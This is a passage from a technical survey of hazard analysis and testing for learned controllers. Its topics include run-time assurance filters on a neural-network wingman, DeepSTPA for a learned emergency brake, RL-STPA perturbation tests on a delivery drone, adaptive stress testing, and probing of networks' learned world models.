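The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the forecast, and the researchers warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate it. The check also makes a dangerous dose less likely but doesn't rule it out. It switches off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made it overreact. The controller's doses then go unchecked until glucose drops below 60 and an emergency rule takes over. All of these tests used a simulator from the same family as UVA-Padova.

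*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) also checks each dose of a learned controller against a forecast, taking the forecast's uncertainty into account. Designers can instead set the limits by hand. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a language model proposes doses, and a fixed program checks them before they reach the pump. The program caps the patient's active insulin and blocks everything except background insulin if, for example, glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute. This blocking rule is close to the sixth rule of the 2021 monitor. A doctor can read and question its numbers, and setting them requires no simulated faults, but the designers still have to choose numbers that suit the patient.

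Some harm builds up too slowly for a rule about a single dose to catch. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the logical language so that a monitor can add up how long a condition holds. One of its rules limits the time glucose spends below 70 mg/dL to less than 4% of a day, or about 58 minutes. A patient could exceed that limit through many short dips.

The extended version of the 2021 work also applies the method outside medicine, to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Under one rule, it is unsafe not to slow down when the gap is shorter than a learned number of seconds and the car is closing in at an increasing rate. Zhou and colleagues note in *KnowSafe* that their approach suits only systems whose state can be described by a limited set of variables. Following another car on a main road meets that condition reasonably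 well, but driving on the streets of Tempe and San Francisco did not.

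## A neural-network wingman and a learned emergency brake: leaving the network closed or opening it

The insulin monitor checked each dose without anyone having to read the controller that chose it. Engineers can similarly protect an aircraft flown by a neural network by adding devices that change or block its dangerous commands. The analyst can then study those devices and leave the network closed, as a team that included engineers from the US Air Force Research Laboratory did in 2022. Alternatively, the analyst can open the network and look for causes of unsafe commands in its training and layers, as researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Warwick did in 2023 with an emergency brake for cars.

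### A wingman with three overrides

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies ordinary STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A human pilot flies the lead aircraft, and a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation flies a second aircraft, the wingman, into formation with it. The wingman stands in for an uncrewed aircraft, but it carries a safety pilot and a test engineer. The team considered two test aircraft, a Learjet and the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft.

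The network's commands pass through a filter on their way to the aircraft, and two more overrides stand behind the filter.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it uses | When it intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Command pitch, roll, speed and yaw | Reported state of both aircraft | Flies by default |
| Filter | Change the network's command | The same reports, and the network's command | The command would bring the wingman too close to the lead or out of its permitted airspace |
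| Envelope monitor | Hand control to the safety pilot | Reported state of the wingman | A value such as airspeed or angle of attack passes its limit |
| Safety pilot | Take over and fly | Instruments and the view outside | Whenever the pilot judges it necessary |

Four of the six hazards concern physical harm:

- H-1: the aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the ground
- H-2: the aircraft loses control
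- H-3: the aircraft leaves its permitted airspace
- H-4: the aircraft manoeuvres so hard that it harms the pilot or itself

The other two are losing test data and failing to carry out the planned test.

The analysis changed the design while it was still on paper. The team found that the crew needed more signals, such as the network's status and which source was commanding the aircraft. The crew must also be able to enter new airspace boundaries during flight. The team therefore required a check that the wingman starts each test far enough from the boundary and the lead for the filter to protect it.

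### How the filter changes a command

This kind of override does not depend on the type of controller it supervises. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A device that responds to height and speed can intervene in the same way whether the controller is an unconscious pilot or a badly trained network.

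The Have Leash filter picks the safe command closest to the one the network asked for:

> choose u to minimise ‖u_des − u‖², subject to ḣᵢ(x, u) + α(hᵢ(x)) ≥ 0 for every i

Here u_des is the network's command, u is the command the aircraft receives, and x is the state of the two aircraft. Each hᵢ is a safety margin, such as the distance to spare before the wingman is too close to the lead, and ḣᵢ is how fast that margin would change under u. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

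Suppose, with invented numbers, that the command is the speed at which the wingman closes on the lead, and that α is one tenth of the margin per second. With a margin of 500 feet, the filter allows up to 50 feet per second, so a command of 30 passes unchanged. With a margin of 200 feet, the limit is 20, so the filter reduces the same command to 20.

A real aircraft cannot change its speed instantly. A wingman can be just outside the minimum distance and closing so fast that no command will prevent a violation. The designers therefore have to define the margins so that a safe command always exists, which requires a model of how the aircraft responds.

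### One cause for the network, nine for the filter

The team went through the signals one by one and recorded how each could be unsafe, why that might happen and what would prevent it. This is a sample:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Provides a command that would lead to one of the hazards | Its training did not take account of safety constraints | Penalise unsafe behaviour in training, or train with a filter in place |
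| Filter | Provides a command that violates safe separation | An aircraft's position report is wrong | Check reports against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are unreasonable |
| Filter | Provides a command that violates safe separation | The angle of attack is outside the range the filter was designed for | Design the filter for the whole range that the envelope monitor permits |
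| Filter | Does not provide a command needed for safe separation | The crew turned it off, then on again when the aircraft were already too close | Warn the crew before they turn it back on |
| Safety pilot | Takes over too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the lead | End the test if this lasts too long |

Hobbs and colleagues list only one cause for an unsafe command from the network, its training. They list nine for an unsafe command from the filter, including a speed sent in feet per second to a component that uses knots. The filter's list is longer because an analyst can find out more about a written program with known inputs than about a network, where "poor training" covers almost anything that could be wrong.

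Like the insulin monitor, the filter has its own process model. The model contains the positions of both aircraft, the boundaries the crew have entered and the assumed response of the wingman, and any of these can be wrong. If the lead's position report in the example above puts it 100 feet further away than it is, the filter will let the wingman come almost 100 feet inside the minimum distance while calculating that the separation is safe. The network and the envelope monitor also depend on the aircraft's sensors, so one bad reading can cause errors in all three, and only the safety pilot has an independent source of information, the view through the window.

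The filter's process model also has no variable for jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead. A wingman that stays in jet wash too long can lose control (H-2), and the filter could steer it there while avoiding a boundary. The team trains the network to stay out of jet wash but leaves enforcement to the safety pilot, which is a reasonable way to handle a known omission. The team assumes that the pilots or ground crew will notice any unexpected condition, but an operational uncrewed aircraft would have no safety pilot on board.

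When the network is left closed, the context in its unsafe control action only repeats the hazards. A command that would lead to a collision is unsafe by definition, but the entry doesn't identify the situations in which, say, a left turn would cause one. The filter calculates this at every moment for separation and airspace. For jet wash, there is only a rough exclusion zone for training, which the team calls an oversimplification.

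The published tables are work in progress, as the team acknowledges, and nobody had yet flown the system they describe.

### From the diagram to real aircraft

Four members of the team later asked whether an aircraft with such a filter could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) notes that conventional testing of a network could take hundreds of billions of hours. It replaces most of the direct evidence about the network with evidence about the filter, because if the filter lets only safe commands through, the aircraft is safe whatever the network commands.

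They examined two sections of the criteria and found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet directly. One requires engineers to evaluate the software for its contribution to hazards. The argument based on the filter partly satisfies this, because it covers only the hazards written into the filter's constraints. It also needs evidence that the models of the aircraft, of disturbances such as wind, and of how closely the aircraft follows its commands are good enough. Engineers therefore have to justify a process model they can review instead of one that nobody can read.

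Later work has begun to supply such evidence. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter designed on a simple aircraft model and tested in a more faithful simulation of the X-62, with a neural network flying. The filter avoided the other aircraft, and the researchers kept the X-62 within its other limits by tuning the filter's parameters. In September 2024, test pilots flew a filter on the real X-62. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. Those flights were a demanding test, but people gave the commands, and a network may produce rapid patterns of commands that a person would not.

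A neural network had already flown another aircraft under simpler overrides. In July 2023 the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron tested learned controllers on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe the pre-flight analysis, which took three sessions of two to five days. They treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protection around it would be sufficient.

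The aircraft's computer kept each command between a minimum and a maximum, but did not check commands in combination. A hard roll and a hard pull might each be acceptable alone but dangerous together. The computer also kept no record of earlier commands, so the network could have swung the aircraft from side to side in growing oscillations without exceeding a limit. The combination of commands and their history are missing variables, like the emergency in the train door example, but here they were missing from the override.

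The remote pilot had a similar problem. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the network was not in control. Bowers and Thomas recommended a clear indication of the network's status. The aircraft's design was already fixed, so the testers had to deal with some problems through procedures that Bowers and Thomas describe as heavy-handed. This part of the analysis assumed the worst about the network, so it could find these flaws without any knowledge of the network's process model or what the network had learned.

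### What 31 earlier studies left out

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, think analysts should look further inside the network. They searched for papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, found 144 and narrowed them to 31, published between 2015 and 2023. Self-driving vehicles were the most common subject. Analysts used STPA unchanged in 14 of the papers and modified it or combined it with another method, such as fault trees, in the other 17.

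The survey found two gaps. The analysts modelled the system's development as well as its operation in only 2 of the 31 papers, and in all 31 they treated the learned component as a single block.

Qi and colleagues propose an extended method, DeepSTPA, to fill both gaps, and demonstrate it on an emergency brake that uses a Deep Q Network. Such a network learns in simulation, where a reward function adds points for good results and deducts them for bad ones. For each possible action, such as braking or not braking, the network estimates the total reward that will follow, and the program normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

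DeepSTPA makes two additions to the control structure:

- **Stages of development.** The developers write the reward function and build the simulated scenarios, train the network, evaluate it and install it in the car. The diagram shows each stage, so an analyst who finds a problem on the road can trace it back.
- **Layers of the network.** Some layers pick out features of the input, others condense them, and the last one produces the estimates. The diagram shows what passes between them.

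Faults in a reward function show why the first addition is useful. Suppose the developers deduct 10 points every time the car brakes and 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian. The best policy is then to brake whenever the chance of hitting a pedestrian exceeds 1%. If they forget to deduct points for hitting a cyclist, a network that learns this reward perfectly will not brake for one, because braking would only lose it 10 points.

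An analyst who models only the finished car can still write down that the brake must act when a cyclist is ahead. But nothing in the car is broken, the sensors detect the cyclist, and the reward function can't be inspected there because developers use it only in training. To find the cause, the analyst has to add the people who wrote the reward function to the model.

### Causes listed as unsafe control actions

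Qi and colleagues give five examples of unsafe control actions for the brake. The Handbook puts the reason for a command in a loss scenario, not in the unsafe control action. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, follow this division closely in their analysis of a remotely piloted model aircraft. One of their unsafe control actions is that the operator raises the flaps at low speed. They list the cause, that the aircraft is slower than the operator realises, in a separate column. Most of the DeepSTPA examples would belong in the column of causes.

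| DeepSTPA's example | What it is by the Handbook's definition |
|---|---|
| The reward function is incomplete | A developer's mistake, with no context |
| A training setting is wrong | A developer's mistake, with no context |
| The brake does not provide the correct signal | An unsafe control action, once the analyst adds a context such as "when a pedestrian is ahead" |
| The kernel or stride in a layer is too large | A possible cause of the missing signal |
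| The network's estimate of future reward differs from the true value | A possible cause of the missing signal: a flawed process model |

The first two are easy to repair if the analyst treats the developers as a controller:

> Development team provides approval to start training when the reward function has no penalty for hitting a cyclist

The analyst can now ask why the team would do this. The team may have believed that the simulated pedestrians would also cover cyclists, or perhaps nobody was responsible for comparing the rewards with the list of hazards. The original wording, "incomplete reward function design", does not lead the analyst to either possibility.

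The kernel example shows how far DeepSTPA opens the network. A kernel is a small window that slides across an image, and the stride is the number of pixels it moves each time. On an image 80 pixels wide, an 8-pixel kernel with a stride of 4 stops at 19 positions, because (80 − 8) / 4 + 1 = 19. With a stride of 8 it stops at only 10, and a distant pedestrian may be harder to detect. A larger kernel covers more of the scene at each stop, so Qi and colleagues oversimplify when they write that it extracts less information. Whether a kernel is too large depends on the objects the brake must detect and on how the network has learned to use the result.

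Kernel size and stride are also design choices, which anyone can look up before training begins. The network's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and DeepSTPA provides no way to interpret them. A layer is also not a controller in the usual sense, because in operation it passes numbers to the next layer and receives no feedback about what happens to them.

Some of the resulting requirements are very general. Qi and colleagues recommend replaying past experiences during training to deal with inaccurate estimates, but the training stage they describe already includes a store of experiences for this purpose. The requirement that the wingman's filter work across the envelope monitor's whole range gives an engineer much more to act on.

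The evidence that DeepSTPA improves on STPA is a table in which its developers rate both methods. They rate STPA's coverage of hazards and causes as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, but they rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. They did not count the hazards each method found or have separate teams analyse the same brake. Their baseline was another group's published analysis of an emergency brake, but they took the brake they analysed from a different paper. DeepSTPA's longer list is weak evidence because a larger diagram will nearly always produce more entries.

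### Does a learned controller need a different method?

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives an example of a control structure with one half for development and the other for operation. The first gap in the survey is thus a gap in how people have used STPA, and an analyst can close it without a new method. Leveson's account of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands shows how such a structure helps. The operators and designers all believed that a catalyst could not react with the liquid they used to warm the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Leveson had to look at how the company managed changes to the plant to explain the operators' false belief. An analyst could likewise ask whether a network's training data still matched the roads.

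The case for changing the method is that developers specify a learned component with a set of training examples instead of a written description. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this specification is always incomplete. The report recommends changing the whole safety engineering process, from requirements to testing. An analyst who has learned to check software against written requirements may not think of the choice of training data as a safety decision, and a diagram with a box for it is a useful reminder.

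Other researchers have proposed extensions for different reasons. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, deal with systems that change their own behaviour during operation. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, are concerned that software developers rarely do hazard analysis because it takes experts and a lot of time. They propose a modified STPA in which a language model does part of the work and people check the critical steps. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) examines how easily analysts can apply STPA to AI systems, and *RL-STPA* adapts its steps for controllers trained by trial and error.

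The first three steps needed little change for the wingman and the XQ-58A, as with the imagined neural-network Autobrake. Step four lacks a method, and DeepSTPA supplies only part of one. It usefully directs the analyst to decisions that people made about the network, but it can't explain why a trained network with a sound reward function and a sensible design still fails to brake.

### A pedestrian sends no position report

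The wingman's filter can calculate the distance between the two aircraft without using the network, because the lead aircraft transmits its position. An override also looks like the safer choice for the emergency brake if step four cannot explain the network, but it would have to rely on the car's own sensors to detect pedestrians. Recognising them in a camera image usually takes another learned component.

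The National Academies describe the same difficulty for a detector meant to keep a system within its operating envelope. If the detector relies on machine learning, for example to recognise fog, its own errors can put the system at risk. An override for the brake could avoid some of this risk by using radar to measure the distance to any object ahead. It would also brake for plastic bags and overhead signs, unless someone added a way to tell them from people.

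## A delivery drone: finding unsafe actions by testing the trained controller

Engineers can still run a trained network and watch what it does, even if they can't explain it or build a reliable override for it. Senczyszyn and colleagues (2026) built RL-STPA, their adaptation of STPA, around such experiments. Analysts still name the hazards and the unsafe control actions (UCAs), but they then disturb the conditions in a simulator to see which disturbances make the controller fail, instead of looking for causes in its design. The example is a delivery drone that has to get past obstacles and land.

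"RL" stands for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training also used for the wingman and the emergency brake. The network learns to favour the actions that earn the most reward. The drone's training used two networks: an actor, which chooses an action at each step, and a critic, which estimates how well the drone is doing. Training took 20 million steps, after 50 trials to find good learning settings.

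### From phases to operating limits

RL-STPA has five main steps:

1. Split the mission into phases. A drone has to descend to land, but should not descend into a tree on the way.
2. Write the UCAs for each phase.
3. Change the conditions systematically, for example by raising the wind one level at a time, and record how often the drone succeeds. Senczyszyn and colleagues call this perturbation testing.
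4. Study the flight paths and match each failure to a UCA.
5. Restrict the drone to the conditions in which it did well, or change the training and start again.

The drone's mission has three phases, and the published results cover the second, in which the drone avoids an obstacle. The most important hazard, H-1, is coming closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
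|---|---|
| Not providing | The drone does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching |
| Providing | The drone makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle |
| Too late | The drone starts to avoid the obstacle too late to pass it safely |
| Stopped too soon | The drone avoids the obstacle too weakly to keep a safe distance |

In the Handbook, a manoeuvre that is too weak would come under "providing". A larger difference is that "obstacle avoidance" is the analysts' name for a stretch of flight in which the network chooses many actions. They therefore have to judge from the drone's path whether it was avoiding anything. The four entries also give little context. None mentions wind or the size of the obstacle, so the analysts have to find out by experiment when each failure happens.

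### Twenty flights past a tree

In each test the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point equally far beyond it. A lidar measures the gap, and a penalty grows as the drone comes inside the minimum separation:

> penalty = −5 × (minimum separation − measured distance) / minimum separation

If the minimum were 2 metres (an invented figure), passing at 1.5 metres would cost 1.25 points and touching the tree would cost 5.

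| Wind | Success rate | 95% interval, if based on 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 22% to 61% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues show 20 flight paths in calm air and 20 in 9 m/s wind. They do not give the number of runs for every wind level, but all the rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs at each level.

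The last column shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with each result. It uses the Wilson formula, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies to small numbers of robot trials:

> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 19 successes in 20 runs, the interval is (1.046 ± 0.135) / 1.192, or about 76% to 99%.

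The drone almost certainly performs worse in wind of 9 m/s than in wind of 4.5 m/s. If the extra wind made no difference, a gap as large as 19 successes against 11 would turn up less than one time in a hundred. But the results don't show that 18 m/s is worse than 9 m/s, since 8 successes against 11 could easily be chance. They also don't show whether 4.5 m/s is worse than calm air.

A drone that completes every test flight can still have a high failure rate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the highest failure rate that n flawless runs still allow, with 95% confidence, as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 runs, that is 13.9%. A drone that hit the tree on one flight in seven would still have a nearly 5% chance of completing 20 flights in a row.

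After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 flawless runs to show a rate below 1%. This is practical in a simulator. If a run took 1,000 steps, 300 runs would add only 300,000 steps to the 20 million used in training. *RoboLab* (2026), which tests robot controllers in simulation, recommends at least 100 runs per task for conclusions about single tasks. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) tested a model of Amazon's MK30 delivery drone in 10,000 pairs of simulated encounters with other aircraft.

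More flights past the same tree would be of limited help. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), on robot hands, notes that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the testers tried, regardless of how often they tried each one. The drone study reports results for one other obstacle, a cluster of three trees in calm air, where the success rate was 90%. With 20 runs, the difference between 90% and 100% could also be due to chance.

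### Successes that were also hazards

The drone got past the single tree in calm air every time, but it broke its minimum separation on the way, which the study itself defines as hazard H-1. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that the breach did not lead to a loss. But STPA assumes the worst case, and a drone that passes too close to a tree could hit it if there were a gust or a longer branch.

The 100% therefore measures how often the drone arrived. The published results do not include the number of calm flights that broke the limit, so readers cannot calculate how often the drone arrived at a safe distance.

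This undermines the study's proposed operating envelope. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind up to 4.5 m/s (about 16 km/h). Judged by H-1, the drone was not yet safe even without wind. Most delivery routes also have trees of different sizes, which puts them outside the envelope.

The testers tried three wind levels up to 4.5 m/s, and the envelope's upper wind limit assumes that the drone also copes with the wind speeds in between. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns against this assumption for autopilots, which may pass a demanding test and fail an easier one. The reported drone tests also change either the wind or the trees, never both, so a cluster of trees in a light wind remains untested even though each condition alone gave 90% or better.

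### What the failed flights reveal

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures at the three-tree cluster to avoidance that was too weak. They give the same UCA as the main reason for the failures at 9 m/s, but add that the drone sometimes reacted too strongly. The list of UCAs has no entry for avoiding an obstacle too strongly, and the analysts should have added one once the tests exposed the problem.

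Finding that the drone overreacts in wind does not explain why it does. The network might have no information about the wind, which would be a missing process-model variable, or it might have the information but never have learned to use it. These faults need different repairs, such as a new sensor for the first and more training for the second, but a table of success rates does not distinguish between them. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures but gives only limited insight into causes.

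They chose to train the controller further, adding a stage of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. *GustPilot* (2026), a system for flying a drone through gates, instead varies the wind at random from one training flight to the next.

Senczyszyn and colleagues left their retraining results for later work, so the study does not show whether the changes helped. Repeating the original test would not settle this, because the drone would have trained at the same wind levels used in that test, and a better score might mean only that it had learned those levels. The testers would need new wind levels, such as 3 or 7 m/s.

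### A learning agent in the analyst's place

Despite its nearly identical name, *STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) uses reinforcement learning as an analysis tool instead of testing a trained controller. It trains an agent to explore a model of the system and collect loss scenarios, so that analysts do not have to work out every sequence by hand.

The example is the screen doors on a railway platform. The analysts carry out steps one to three of STPA, then program the result as a small simulation. The doors have four positions (closed, opening, open, closing), the train has three states (stopped, ready to leave, moving), and an obstacle is either present or absent, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. With two commands, "open" and "close", there are 48 combinations of state and command. The analysts class half of them as hazardous.

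The agent earns a point for each safe command, and an unsafe one ends the run. Even after training, it picks commands at random according to its learned probabilities, so it still makes mistakes. The program recorded the path to each mistake over 1,000 test runs. In one path, the train is stopped and the doors are opening. They finish opening, the train gets ready to leave, and the agent commands "open" again instead of "close".

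Chang and colleagues obtained 38 such scenarios from 4 hazards and 11 UCAs. The most frequent hazard, at 38% of the total, was that the doors stayed open as the train prepared to leave. The researchers suggest that designers use such frequencies to set priorities. But the frequencies are specific to this agent and this model. A real door controller's program does not choose commands at random, and an agent with more training would make different mistakes.

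The results also depend on the analysts' model, as Chang and colleagues recognise. Their program rewards the agent for opening the doors whenever there is an obstacle, even if the train is moving. In one of the 38 scenarios, the agent opens a closed door on a moving train because of an obstacle, and the program counts this as a safe step. It records a hazard only when the agent continues to open the door after the obstacle has gone.

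Thomas's check for conflicts would have caught this, because the list of hazards includes both opening the door of a moving train and closing it on an obstacle. The agent could not catch it, because it learned what was safe from the rewards. The model also has no variable for an emergency, so the agent would never find the case of passengers trapped by smoke, however long it explored.

An engineer could also check all 48 combinations by hand. The method would be more useful on a system too large for that, but Chang and colleagues have not yet tested it on one.

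### Searching for rare failures

Good controllers fail too rarely for a few random tests to be of much use. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained controllers for four standard simulated tasks until they failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. Even at the highest of those failure rates, 20 random tests would find no failures about 96% of the time.

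Automated searches are meant to find such failures sooner. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is a well-established method for finding the most likely failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how it works. A search program controls the random events in a simulation, while the controller under test responds as it normally would. For a drone, these events could be gusts of wind. The search program receives its own rewards:

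- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a deduction if it does not, which is larger the further the controller was from failing
- the logarithm of the probability of each event along the way

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the last item steers the search towards the most likely chain of events. Suppose a drone would crash after either two gusts in a row, each with a 10% probability, or one stronger gust with a 5% probability. The two gusts together have a probability of only 1%, so the last item steers the search towards the single gust.

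The search program can work without access to the controller's internal logic. The 2018 work tested a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision warning system, which the FAA supplied only as a compiled program. In a set of almost 6 million simulated encounters, aircraft with ACAS X came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters. A tester picking encounters at random would need more than 5,000, on average, to find one.

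A variant runs two versions of a controller side by side and looks for events that make one fail but not the other. This would suit the retrained drone because it could reveal whether the extra training had made the controller handle any situation worse.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that these searches tend to find failures that no controller could have prevented, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. They reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search.

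### When a search finds nothing

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system. A search program steers two other ships, changing each one's course up to five times, to try to cause a collision. It succeeded in 68 of 100 traffic situations. This is not an estimate of how often the system fails at sea, where other ships are not normally steered to cause a collision.

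The team then made the system turn to port instead of starboard and ran the same search program again. The program caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 situations, but after the team trained it on both versions of the system, it caused collisions in 55. Most of the apparent improvement in safety came from using a search program trained only on the starboard version.

Retraining the search program takes a lot of computing time, since a single training run generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores. The learning algorithm that performed best on average found no collisions in some situations where other algorithms did.

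Lin and colleagues found that a guided search can do worse than random testing. In one of their tasks, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Random testing needed 492 tests on average to find the first failure, while a search guided by the controller's reward needed 2,341. Every successful run earned the same reward, so the reward could not guide the search toward runs that came close to failing.

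Their own method found the first failure after 63 tests. A person says which situations should be hardest, such as a cart already moving fast, and the method tries those first while spreading some tests over all the others. Many failures clustered where the task was hardest, but some were isolated points elsewhere. The method needed 444 tests in a task where people had guessed the difficult region slightly wrong.

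Another way to save tests is to predict their outcomes. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator on records of the controller's training and uses it to predict how each possible test would unfold. The search then runs real tests on the cases that look most likely to fail. On three tasks, this method found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best earlier method with the same number of tests.

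Xu and colleagues also found that earlier evaluations overstated how well such searches worked. Some counted repeats of known failures, and others relied on failures from the training records, although the controller had since improved. When the team reran 4,547 parking tests with the finished controller, 71 recorded failures became successes and 20 recorded successes became failures.

### Using the list to choose the tests

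Testing the drone revealed a sharp decline somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s, which no analyst could have located from a list of hazards. Tests can also reveal behavior that nobody would think to ask about. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports from 1,000 runs through random obstacle courses that a learned drone controller could not easily turn back when it needed to.

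But a test detects only what its designers count as a failure. A search for crashes would have missed the calm flights that came too close to the tree. An analyst who started from H-1 would have set the program to search for any breach of the minimum separation, and would have found some in the first tests.

The list of UCAs also shows where tests are missing. One of the four UCAs is avoiding an obstacle that isn't there, but every reported flight had a tree in the way, so none could have revealed it. Flying the drone over open ground would test for this. The MK30 tests include a more general check, which runs each encounter twice with the same aircraft on the same paths, once with the avoidance manoeuvre and once without. If the drone collides only in the run with the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre caused the collision.

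Failures in a simulator may not occur in reality, and real failures may not occur in the simulator, as with the simulated patients. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a small number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, then uses the corrected predictions to choose further tests. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and competing methods. This helps when the simulator is inaccurate about a situation it includes. However, a search cannot find a collision with a power line until somebody adds power lines to the simulation, whereas an analyst can write "the drone does not avoid a power line" without a simulator.

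## A route-finding model with a false map: working out what a learned controller believes

The delivery drone's tests could not show why its network failed in strong wind. To explain such a failure, an analyst has to find out what the network represents as true. Researchers have tried to infer this from a network's outputs, its choices between goals and its internal activity. Their experiments use simulated taxis, planets and robots, and none of the papers includes a hazard analysis, so any application of their findings to loss scenarios is an inference.

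### Valid directions, impossible streets

In an influential early experiment, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) used records of New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned each route into a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained networks to predict the next direction without giving them the map.

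The team trained separate networks on three kinds of route: the shortest path, the shortest path after random changes to the street lengths, and a random walk through the city. All three networks gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new journeys. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

Valid directions are weak evidence of a correct map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

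They therefore added two stricter measures. The compression score measures how well the network accepts the same continuations for two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuations should be valid for only one of them, and the distinction score measures how many of these differences the network detects. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

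| Training routes | Compression (perfect = 1) | Distinction (perfect = 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with changed lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, the team drew the map implied by each network's directions. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route could not otherwise fit. Even the random-walk network's map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east and streets that would have to pass over others. The team then took correct routes and inserted random errors at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the team concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

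That check rules out occasional random slips, but the network could still have the right map and lose track of its position on it. A driver with a perfect map who is one block away from where they think they are will also try to turn into streets that don't exist. A later paper, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, changed the test journeys to require no longer planning than the training routes, so that poor planning wouldn't be mistaken for a bad map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) then reported finding an accurate map inside the random-walk network. The 2024 experiment still shows that a network can give good directions and have serious weaknesses, but a false map no longer explains those weaknesses in the random-walk network.

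### Good orbits, wrong forces

The same group next asked whether a network that predicts well has learned the law governing what it predicts (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

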